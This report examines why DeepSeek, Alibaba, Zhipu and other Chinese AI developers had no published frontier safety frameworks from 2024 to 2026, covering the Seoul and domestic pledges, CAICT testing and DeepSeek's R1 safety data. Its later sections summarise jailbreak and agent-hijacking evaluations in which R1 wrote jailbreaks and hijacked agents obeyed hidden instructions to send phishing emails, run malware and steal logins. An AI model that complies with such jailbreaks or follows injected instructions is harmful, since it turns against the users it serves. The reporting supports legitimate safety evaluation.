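# Missing frontier safety frameworks at DeepSeek and other leading Chinese AI developers, 2024 to 2026

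## What a frontier safety framework is and how its absence is established

A frontier safety framework is a public document in which an AI developer names the severe harms its most advanced models could cause, sets the level of ability at which a model would become too dangerous, and promises particular measures if a model reaches that level. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Developers began to publish these documents voluntarily in 2023. Because a company makes these promises before it has the model, governments, customers and researchers can hold it to them.

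China's leading AI developers had no frontier safety frameworks for most of the period from 2024 to 2026. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) had published none by June 2026, although all three had signed safety commitments in China. Exame reported in *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) that DeepSeek then issued a policy on 3 December 2026 setting safety conditions for releasing model weights, the files that let outsiders run a model on their own machines. Claiming that a company has no framework requires knowing what would have counted as one and who looked for it.

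### The parts of a framework

The frameworks differ a good deal in wording and strictness. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, breaks them into nine elements, but five parts are enough to recognise a framework.

A frontier safety framework names the risks it covers. Google DeepMind sorts them into two groups, one for misuse, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and one for automated AI research and misalignment. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science, most frameworks concentrate on CBRN weapons, cyber capabilities and models that act autonomously. A minority add large-scale discrimination or child sexual exploitation. Some developers also define "severe" harm in numbers. The Future of Life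 Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of companies by an American non-profit, records that for OpenAI a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI sets its threshold at a hundred deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

A frontier safety framework sets capability thresholds. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, a model crosses the CBRN-3 threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It crosses the higher CBRN-4 threshold if it could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. Both thresholds are based on what a model could help someone do, so a developer can act before any harm occurs.

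A frontier safety framework commits the developer to evaluations, which test whether a model has reached a threshold. Microsoft promises a deeper assessment of any capability it tracks, and then rates the model low, medium, high or critical for that capability. Careless testing makes a model look safer than it is. Seven of the twelve policies in METR's analysis commit to drawing out a model's full ability.

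A frontier safety framework ties measures to the thresholds. OpenAI's framework has two levels. The company promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. If a model reaches Critical during development, safeguards must be in place while development continues, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In the first version of its framework, Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached its critical level and whose risks it could not mitigate.

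Finally, a framework covers governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the harm scenarios behind each threshold, but the company's leadership can override the group. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute counted this against OpenAI. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer and provides for outside review of its risk reports.

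### From the first policies to the Seoul commitments

METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published version 1.0 of its policy that September. A month later, the British government encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before the first AI Safety Summit, which it was hosting at Bletchley Park. Its accompanying paper, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), already described the core of a framework, in which a company sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to specific mitigations at each one, and is prepared to pause if they are missing. OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published their own frameworks. Three such policies existed when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) first compared them.

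On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists one Chinese firm among them, Zhipu. The text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits signatories to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which took place in France in February 2025.

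They also agreed on what the framework had to contain. Each signatory must set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. It must also describe the mitigations that will keep risk below the thresholds and the process it will follow if a model meets or exceeds one. In the extreme case, it will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Home governments may have a say in the thresholds "as appropriate", which allows for very different relations between companies and states.

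One clause lets companies withhold details whose publication would increase risk, or would reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit to society, though they should still share those details with trusted actors such as their own government. The clause covers details of implementation, so signatories are still expected to publish the framework itself. However, the commitments are voluntary, and the text contains no penalty for missing the deadline.

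According to MLex (2025), four more companies signed on 7 February 2025: Nvidia, Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. They had only days to fulfil the promise, because the Paris summit opened the following week.

### What does not count

Four kinds of document often pass for a framework, and Chinese companies have produced or obtained most of them.

A list of AI principles sets out values such as fairness, transparency or human control, but does not specify a test result that would stop a release. General accounts of corporate governance do not specify one either. IBM, a Seoul signatory, summarised its existing AI governance practices, but METR did not count the summary because it was not a framework for managing severe risks.

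A model card, or system card, describes one model, is usually published on the day of release, and may report safety tests. A framework sets out in advance which test results would matter and what the company would do in response. Without a framework, a company can publish an alarming score in a model card and still release the model without breaking any promise.

A licence or filing under Chinese rules mainly concerns what a service may produce. Jackson (2025), in *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules*, cites a Financial Times report that the Cyberspace Administration of China reviewed models by asking them about politically sensitive topics and about Xi Jinping. The "safe" model in her headline is a version of a DeepSeek model that Huawei and Zhejiang University trained to avoid toxic speech, politically sensitive content and incitement to illegal behaviour.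 Approval of this kind does not establish whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen. It also comes from a regulator, whereas a frontier safety framework is a set of commitments a company makes for itself.

A signed pledge is the easiest document to mistake for a frontier safety framework, because the wording can be so similar. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu all signed the domestic commitments, in which companies promise to "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines", but signing does not itself set any baselines. The Seoul commitments are also only a promise. The French company Mistral signed them in May 2024 and had still published no framework two years later.

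A developer counts as having published a frontier safety framework if it has issued its own public document that addresses severe risks and contains both thresholds and consequences. A confidential submission to a ministry does not count because it is not public, and an industry-wide pledge does not count because the company did not issue it itself. Content-moderation policies do not address severe risks, and most statements of principle lack thresholds, consequences, or both.

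This is a stricter rule than METR's. METR counts twelve published policies, including three that it finds have no capability thresholds (Naver's, Cohere's and Nvidia's). Both rules give the same result for the Chinese companies, since none of the twelve policies is Chinese. The stricter rule does not measure quality. xAI passes it, although a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute judged that xAI's thresholds were in effect not binding, because no one at the company has defined authority to act on them.

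### METR's list and the AI Safety Index

METR's running list of published policies, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included twelve companies in December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR's home page still gave the same total in May 2026. All twelve had signed the Seoul commitments. METR named six signatories that had published no such policy, including all three Chinese ones, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. It put IBM and Samsung in a separate category, Samsung because its framework covers AI that runs on devices. By METR's count, then, twelve of the seventeen signatories from outside China had published a policy, compared with none of the three from China. Three companies are too few to prove anything about a country.

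For the Future of Life Institute's index, staff gather evidence on each company from public documents and a questionnaire, and arrange it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven independent experts then give letter grades in the domains they know, using absolute standards and no fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averages the grades within each domain, then averages the domain results to get an overall grade. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses evidence collected up to 3 June 2026.

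| Company | Published framework | Grade for safety frameworks | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Yes | C- | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | Yes | D | F (0.65) |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | No | D- | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- (0.87) |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F (0.47) |
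| Mistral | No | F | F (0.33) |

The second column is a better guide than the grades to whether a company has a framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have none but scored above an F because reviewers gave them a little credit for having dedicated safety teams. Companies without a framework also got some credit for the pledges they had signed, which one reviewer called "generic and used only as a reference". The second column also shows that the gap extends beyond China to Mistral, which is based in the European Union, is subject to its AI law, and came last overall.

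The index includes the same comment on each of the three Chinese companies: "its rating largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership." The reviewers seem to mean that the companies' scores owed more to regulation than to their own initiative. The index's background notes on Chinese rules do not clearly support that judgement for this domain. They describe local rules in Shanghai and Shenzhen that do not directly apply to the three companies, voluntary national standards, and policy guidance without legal force. None of these would have required or prevented a framework.

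### How far the records can be trusted

METR lists a company as missing a framework only if it signed the Seoul commitments, so DeepSeek and Alibaba do not appear on its page. The index includes only three Chinese developers. Neither record establishes whether Tencent, ByteDance or Moonshot has a framework, so the evidence has to come from what each company has published. Both records also predate DeepSeek's December 2026 policy.

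A harder problem is that researchers who work mainly in English could miss a document that exists only in Chinese, on a company's developer site or in the proceedings of an industry conference. METR's page does not describe a search in Chinese. The index is less likely to have missed such a document. Its staff cite a Chinese-language site for the text of the domestic commitments, and its panel includes Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, although the index's publisher does not disclose which experts graded which domain. Companies could also point out anything the staff had overlooked. Z.ai returned the questionnaire, and the index still records no framework for it. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not reply, so the finding for them depends more heavily on the search.

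Companies' answers can mislead as well. In its previous edition, of late 2025, the Future of Life Institute marked Z.ai's framework on one sheet as published, with implementation in progress. But on the risk identification sheet, the Future of Life Institute (2025) entered "No safety framework publicly found" three times, apparently once for Z.ai, since the edition covered only three companies besides the five with known frameworks. Z.ai most likely rated itself, because the label nearly matches an answer option in a questionnaire that the Future of Life Institute (2025) had used that summer. METR listed the company, under the name Zhipu, as unpublished in December 2025, as does the 2026 index. A company's description of its own framework does not meet the rule without a document that anyone can read.

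None of this shows what companies do in private. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of thirty AI agents, found a safety framework for only one of the five agents from companies incorporated in China, on a looser definition than the one used here, and cautions that compliance "may simply not be documented publicly". When DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025 without mentioning safety evaluations in the system card, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* suspected that the company had run none, but allowed that it might have run them without disclosing them.

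A published framework does not prove careful practice either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks and found most of them weak. A company that adopted the best practice of every peer would score only 54 per cent, which is three times the median. Reviewers for the 2026 index complained that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all loosened earlier promises to pause, but they could make that complaint only because the promises had been published. In June 2026, outsiders had no threshold against which to check a release from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu, however much testing those companies did internally.

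## The safety commitments Chinese companies signed at home

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed the AI Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺), six voluntary promises about how they would manage the risks of their models. The AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), an industry body under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, launched the pledge. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the same ministry, drafted it and has handled the follow-up. Fourteen of the seventeen, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have not signed the Seoul commitments. For those fourteen, this pledge is the most likely place to find any promise to publish a frontier safety framework.

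### The signatories

The list at the foot of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) covers most of the Chinese AI industry:

- **Internet and technology groups:** Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Volcano Engine, the cloud business of ByteDance
- **Start-ups that build large language models:** DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI
- **Older AI specialists:** Fourth Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii and SenseTime
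- **Telecoms and cybersecurity:** China Mobile, China Telecom's AI subsidiary and 360

Moonshot, the start-up behind the Kimi models, is the obvious absence from the original signatories. It may have joined later, since CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2025), a research report on AI safety governance released in January 2026, counts 22 signatories by then but does not name the five newcomers. The signing date is also in some doubt. The archived English text is dated 1 December, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing-based safety organisation, gives 24 December.

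The seventeen signatories include most of China's leading developers, and Concordia AI called the pledge the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had yet taken. The signatories are a small part of the AIIA, which had 1,439 member organisations by February 2026, according to *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026), a report from SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standard-setting.

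### The six promises

**Commitment I** is about organisation. Each company will put a named person in charge of AI safety, set up a specialist team, and manage risk throughout development and deployment. It will define its own "realistic safety risk baselines" and take "appropriate" safety measures when it releases open-source models. The baselines are the closest the pledge comes to a frontier safety framework, but the text does not define what a baseline is. It could be a dangerous ability that no released model may have, or the largest acceptable share of test prompts that draw a forbidden answer. In the Chinese text of the pledge's 2025 version, whose English wording is almost the same, the baselines are to suit "actual needs" (符合实际需求), which each company judges for itself.

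Under **Commitment II**, expert teams will red-team every model before its release or update, deliberately attacking it to find out how it fails. For large models, the companies will give priority to testing general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. These priorities do not include biological weapons or cyberattacks.

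Commitments III and IV, on data and infrastructure, are the most detailed in the pledge. Companies promise to look for poisoned training data, encrypt operational data, and keep models from leaking trade secrets or users' files. They also promise to regularly penetration-test the software and hardware that run their AI systems and to prepare an emergency procedure that assigns responsibility for each step.

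**Commitment V** covers transparency. Companies will disclose their safety governance measures and explain their models' capabilities, suitable uses and limitations. They may inform the public of potential risks through model documentation or service agreements.

In **Commitment VI**, the companies promise to research the safety of frontier applications, such as agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and robots, and to share what they find. The risks it lists are bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements". The last is the only mention of anything like loss of control. The companies make no promise here about their own products.

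### The domestic text beside the Seoul text

A month after the signing, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, compared the Chinese commitments with the Seoul ones in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025). Some sentences were identical, and he concluded that the Seoul commitments had probably inspired the Chinese ones directly. He reports that the organisers of the Seoul summit had approached Chinese companies beforehand, although only Zhipu signed at the time. He also thinks China tends to launch its own version of an international idea before joining the international one. For example, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023.

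| Subject | Domestic commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Before every release or update | Yes, to identify severe threats |
| Transparency | Abilities, suitable uses and limits of a model | Abilities and limits of a model |
| Safety organisation | Specialist team and a named leader | Accountable governance |
| Data and infrastructure | Detailed promises | Less detail |
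| Open-source releases | "Appropriate" measures | No specific promise |
| Thresholds | Each company's own baselines, undefined | Thresholds for severe risks |
| Halt | None | No development or deployment if a company cannot keep risk below the thresholds |
| Published framework | None | Due by the February 2025 summit |

The commitments in the upper rows of the table are similar, but less so than Singer suggests. He describes both sets of companies as promising red-teaming to identify severe threats, but the Chinese text commits companies to red-teaming without mentioning severe threats. A company could keep commitment II by testing only for wrong medical advice.

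The domestic text makes fuller promises than the Seoul one on data and infrastructure. It also adds a line on open-source releases, which matters for companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba that publish their model weights. But that line does not name any measure, and many of the usual protections, such as filtering a model's answers or blocking abusive accounts, work only while the developer runs the model itself.

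The Seoul provisions missing from the domestic pledge are all ones that define a safety framework. The domestic signatories do not promise to say which abilities would make a model too dangerous. They promise to have processes for reducing risk, but they do not say what they will do if those processes fail, and nothing in the pledge would oblige them to hold back a model. They also do not promise to publish any particular document. Commitment V covers "safety and security governance measures", with no date attached, and a company could satisfy it with a web page about its safety team. Concordia AI noted at the time that the Seoul commitments put more emphasis on critical risk thresholds.

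### How CAICT followed up

The pledge has no binding enforcement, but CAICT asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying it out, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for safety evaluations. Concordia AI reports that, in the same request, CAICT referred to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and encouraged the companies to share their methods for evaluating risk. The organisers therefore knew what a frontier safety framework looked like and pointed companies towards two examples within three months of the signing. This was only encouragement, however, and the March deadline was for sending information to CAICT.

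According to CAICT, eighteen companies published 43 examples of their safety practices on a dedicated website in July 2025, covering safety teams, risk management plans, red-teaming methods, emergency response and safety risk baselines. A published baseline tied to a severe risk would be a large step towards a frontier safety framework.

CAICT's own report gives reason to doubt that the baselines were of that kind. In it, CAICT advises developers to set criteria for both basic red lines and frontier risks. Its example for basic red lines is Alibaba, which has set out compliance points on personal information, content security, model security and intellectual property. Its example for frontier risks is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, even though CAICT had 43 Chinese disclosures to choose from.

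Nobody appears to have checked the disclosures independently. CAICT suggests that the industry could in future use tests and third-party cooperation to verify them, which implies that this was not yet regular practice. Still, most voluntary pledges get less follow-up than this. Singer points out that an earlier AIIA pledge laid the groundwork for binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so companies have some reason to take these requests seriously.

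### The July 2025 version and DeepSeek's reported absence

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT and several partners, including Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, launched an expanded version, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework. Although it is called a framework, it is another pledge. They launched it in the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of research institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes.

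Secrss' *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), a repost of CAICT's announcement on a Chinese security news site, gives the full text in both languages. The first five commitments are almost unchanged from 2024. The sixth adds a promise to assess how people might misuse AI in frontier fields and to prevent misuse in "high-risk scenarios", which the text does not list. It drops the 2024 promise to study bias, discrimination and uncontrollable elements in agents and robots, so the text no longer refers to loss of control, although CAICT presented it as stronger on frontier risk. A new seventh commitment covers public education about AI and international cooperation, including sharing experience in identifying and reducing risk. The commitments still do not include thresholds, a halt or a public framework.

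It is less clear who signed the second round of commitments. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that key stakeholders, "notably including DeepSeek", were conspicuously absent from it. A reader disputed this in a comment on the article, arguing that the second round was only the AIIA's plan for future work, so companies had not yet signed it, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the first round.

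The published text supports the reader's first point. It lists no companies, only the members of CnAISDA as its initiators, and the association's founding members were universities, state-backed laboratories and government-affiliated think tanks. CAICT said it would work with "signatory companies" to implement the new version but did not name them. DeepSeek's absence from a list of research institutions would mean very little. The comment's other claim is harder to settle, because CAICT's report counts the companies that disclosed their practices but does not name them. It is safest to say that DeepSeek signed in 2024, that no published list shows it or any other developer signing in 2025, and that there is no evidence it withdrew.

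CAICT launched a separate Open-Source Safety Initiative for Large Models at the same conference, with partners that included Ant Group, the British Standards Institution and a United Nations agency. The initiative calls on the global AI community to set safety standards, secure open-source infrastructure, encourage responsible use and cooperate internationally, according to City News Service's *Open source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025). These appeals don't specify what a developer should check before publishing a model's weights.

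### The agent pledges of 2026

In early February 2026, thirteen companies signed a further set of commitments on the safety of AI agents, again under the AIIA. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* mentions them in passing while describing the alarm over OpenClaw, an agent that spread so quickly in China that several government bodies issued warnings about it that winter and spring. It does not name the companies or reproduce the text. SESEC's summary of the AIIA's plenary meeting on 3 February lists six research outputs and a joint initiative on green AI, but no agent commitments. It is therefore unclear which of the original signatories joined, or whether the lower number reflects reluctance or a narrower subject.

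The subject is at least closer to the concerns of a frontier safety framework, since an agent can act on a harmful instruction, while a chatbot can only answer it. The next pledge covered how agents collect and use personal data, which is further from those concerns. The China Internet Association, a different industry body, released it in July 2026. Its first 31 signatories included Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and Volcano Engine, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). Chinese companies were willing to sign increasingly specific pledges, but these dealt more with privacy and the everyday use of agents than with catastrophic harm.

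### CAICT's tests of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu models

CAICT also tests models itself, which gives outsiders a partial check on the companies. It launched its AI Safety Benchmark with the AIIA in April 2024, at first to test content security (keeping illegal or politically unacceptable material out of a model's answers), data security and ethics. CAICT says the benchmark now uses more than a million test items and over twenty attack methods.

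In July 2025 CAICT released results for fifteen models from three companies that had signed the domestic commitments. Nine were from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reports the ratings:

| CAICT's rating | Models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
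| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

Eleven of the fifteen models were therefore at medium or high risk. CAICT anonymised most of the detailed results, so readers generally cannot match ratings to companies. However, at least five of Alibaba's nine models must have been rated medium or high, because DeepSeek and Zhipu had only six models between them. No similar conclusion follows for DeepSeek or Zhipu, whose models could account for all four of the better ratings or for both of the worst.

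The tests seem to have been about coding. ChinAI discusses them as assessments of code-writing models, and CAICT describes a coding test set of more than 15,000 items, built by adding malicious instructions to snippets from real open-source projects. Results of this kind show how readily a model goes along with a harmful request, but they do not show how much it would help a capable attacker, which is what a capability threshold depends on. A "high risk" rating here is therefore quite different from a "High" rating in OpenAI's framework, which triggers a promise about deployment. ChinAI reports no consequence for the two models that CAICT rated high.

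CAICT has published other worrying findings, again mainly about what models say. In a joint test with Ant Group, 6 per cent of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 touched on sensitive categories, which the testers called a new type of content security risk. CAICT also found that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced 200 per cent more harmful content when testers tried to induce it.

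The second version of the benchmark, from February 2026, adds a "frontier safety" category that covers deception, loss of control, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields, as well as categories for agents and particular industries. On paper, this is close to what Western developers test for. The 2026 testing programme is narrower. Companies could register models for tests in June and July, after which CAICT would issue certificates and publicise results. The tests ChinAI highlighted included the safety of coding models, AI smartphones and model development platforms, as well as automated tests of agents. Concordia AI judged that the categories for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark, and that it was unclear when CAICT would test the frontier risks systematically. CAICT's first results of 2026 were for agents that run on users' devices. The agents rarely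 produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

### Keeping every promise without a framework

A developer could keep all six promises of December 2024 without publishing a frontier safety framework. For example, it could appoint a head of safety and a team, which would write an internal baseline allowing a model to fail only a small share of content tests. It could red-team each model before release, mostly with questions about law and medicine, and fix the problems it finds. It could encrypt its data and make sure its servers pass penetration tests. It could also publish a document on each model's abilities and limitations, release papers on the safety of agents, and reply on time when CAICT asks about its progress.

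The strongest argument against this conclusion is that signatories arguably must disclose their safety risk baselines, because commitment I requires them to define the baselines and commitment V requires them to disclose their governance measures. Some companies apparently did disclose baselines in July 2025. But even under this reading, a company chooses what its baseline measures, which could be prohibited content, and does not have to say what happens when a model crosses it. The 2025 version does not fix this, because a company can assess misuse in high-risk scenarios without publishing the assessment.

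The pledge did not prevent companies from publishing a framework either. Publishing one would go a long way towards meeting commitment I and part of commitment V, and CAICT had already recommended two American examples. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and the other companies that signed only at home could choose not to have a framework without breaking their promises. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI could not, because they had also signed the Seoul commitments, and they broke that promise by not having one.

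## DeepSeek before its policy: internal tests and no published framework

DeepSeek is a start-up in Hangzhou that publishes the weights of its models under the permissive MIT License, along with a technical report on each. The domestic commitments it signed in December 2024 did not require a frontier safety framework, and it had none from the release of its R1 model in January 2025 until December 2026. During that time it released some safety information, mostly about whether its models give offensive or illegal answers. Most of what the public learned about more serious risks came from outsiders.

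### The release of R1

R1 is a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. On a set of hard competition maths problems it scored 79.8 per cent, about level with OpenAI's o1 at 79.2 per cent. The paper DeepSeek published with the model in January 2025 documented no tests of whether R1 could help someone make a weapon or attack a network, or could escape human control.

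Outsiders began testing R1 almost at once. Enkrypt AI, a Boston AI security company, found that 45 per cent of its prompts for harmful content got past the model's safety training, according to Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek-R1 more readily generates dangerous content than other large language models*. It also claimed that R1 was three and a half times as likely as o1 or Claude 3 Opus to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear content. The findings were preliminary, and Enkrypt AI had a commercial interest in them.

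*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, an academic paper from April 2025, reported that R1 responded harmfully to a substantial share of unsafe prompts. It found some evidence that R1 was much less safe than V3, which DeepSeek had released a month before R1. R1 could also write jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering what it would normally refuse, and these worked on R1 itself and on small models from Google and Meta. The researchers were not surprised, because R1 had not gone through extensive safety training.

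### The safety evaluation in *Nature*

DeepSeek published its own safety evaluation of R1 in a supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues. This was a revised version of the R1 paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025. DeepSeek did at least part of the evaluation after releasing R1, since the team collected benchmark scores from a Stanford leaderboard in April 2025 and compared R1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic launched a month after R1.

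The team ran four sets of tests. The first used six public benchmarks, which cover topics such as discrimination, self-harm, scams and violence. The second used 1,120 questions the team wrote itself, half in Chinese and half in English, spread over 28 kinds of harm. The third used translations of these questions into 50 languages, and the fourth combined them with 2,232 jailbreak instructions. For the team's own questions, an OpenAI model judged whether each answer was safe, unsafe or a refusal. The team reports that these judgements matched human ones in over 95 per cent of a sample.

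DeepSeek tested its models with and without the filter it runs on its own service. The filter checks each user message against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to V3 with eleven safety standards, and V3's verdict determines whether the service withdraws the answer. The standards forbid advice on hacking and on making weapons or controlled biochemicals. They also forbid profanity, breaches of "local policies", and predictions of earthquakes or stock market crashes.

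| Model | Average on public benchmarks (higher is safer) | Unsafe answers to DeepSeek's questions | Unsafe answers after a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 with filter | 95.0 | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| R1 without filter | 85.9 | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| V3 with filter | 96.3 | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| V3 without filter | 91.5 | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94.6 | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| o1 | 93.6 | 9.0% | 12.1% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 92.2 | 22.0% | 30.4% |
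| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.3 | 13.8% | 29.7% |

With the filter, R1 did about as well as the best of its rivals, partly because it refused 87.3 per cent of the jailbreak prompts. Without the filter, it gave unsafe answers to most of those prompts. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model on its own has a moderate level of safety, comparable to GPT-4o's. That is fair for plain questions, but R1 gave unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts nearly three times as often as GPT-4o did.

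The comparison is somewhat unfair to R1 because its rivals' results include any filters their developers run. But the unfiltered results are the important ones for an open-weight model, because the filter does not come with the download. The team advises developers who build services on R1 to add a similar filter, which a careful business might do but an attacker would not.

R1 without the filter scored only 35 per cent on HarmBench, one of the six benchmarks, which the team attributes to copyright questions, such as requests for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". The team's claim that R1 does exceptionally well on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour, a group that includes terrorism and cybercrime, is true only with the filter. The filter reduced the share of unsafe answers in that group from 28.9 per cent, the worst of any model tested, to 6.6 per cent.

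Like Enkrypt's prompts and CAICT's coding tests, all of these tests measure how readily a model answers harmful questions, not whether it has dangerous capabilities. In the main paper, the team acknowledges that better reasoning makes R1's dangerous plans more workable, giving explosives as an example, and that outsiders could weaken a public model's protections by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own data). The safety report contains no test of either risk. It also sets no score that would have delayed a release, and R1 had already been public for months when the report appeared.

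Even so, DeepSeek gave outsiders far more information than it had in January, including a very bad jailbreak result for its own model alongside better results for its competitors' models.

### One unnamed source on internal tests

In the same month as the *Nature* paper, a press report cited an unnamed source who said that DeepSeek tested its models internally for frontier risks but did not publish the results. DeepSeek's public documents don't mention any such testing.

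In an undated statement on how it trains its models, DeepSeek lists internal risk management systems, safety assessments and red-team testing among its safety measures, but it gives no results. The misuse risks it names are privacy, copyright, data security, content safety, bias and discrimination. The statement is therefore evidence that DeepSeek tests its models, but not that it tests them for severe risks.

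The claim comes from one unnamed insider, who may have wanted to make the company look responsible, and nobody outside could check it. It is weak evidence, but it somewhat raises the likelihood that DeepSeek had run at least a few dangerous-capability evaluations by September 2025. It does not show how hard the testers tried to draw out a model's full ability, what they found, or whether anyone at the company could have stopped a release because of the findings. It also cannot cover V4 or V4.1, which came later.

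It is unclear why DeepSeek did not report frontier-risk tests elsewhere. The *Nature* supplement, which was detailed enough to discuss song lyrics, would have been a natural place to mention them, as would the V3.2 system card three months later. DeepSeek may have done little of this testing, or it may have kept the results private because they were alarming or would help attackers.

Even if the source was right and the tests were good, DeepSeek would still have had no frontier safety framework, because it had not told the public which results it would consider too dangerous or what it would do about them. If an internal test had shown that V3.2 could run a serious cyberattack, DeepSeek could have released the weights anyway, and outsiders would have had no reason to suspect it. Its F for safety frameworks in the AI Safety Index is therefore consistent with careful work inside the company.

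### The US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US standards agency NIST, published an outside evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared R1, the updated R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights itself, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. Its results therefore describe the models without DeepSeek's filter.

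When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working for a user. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average twelve times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as those built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

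The US government had an interest in the outcome. The Commerce Secretary announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates", and CAISI also scored the models on how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. But CAISI's jailbreak result is close to DeepSeek's own figure of 85.9 per cent for R1 without a filter, although the versions and prompts differed. This similarity between the findings of a rival government and the company is a good reason to believe both. Open weights probably do not explain the whole gap with the American models, since one of them, gpt-oss, also has open weights.

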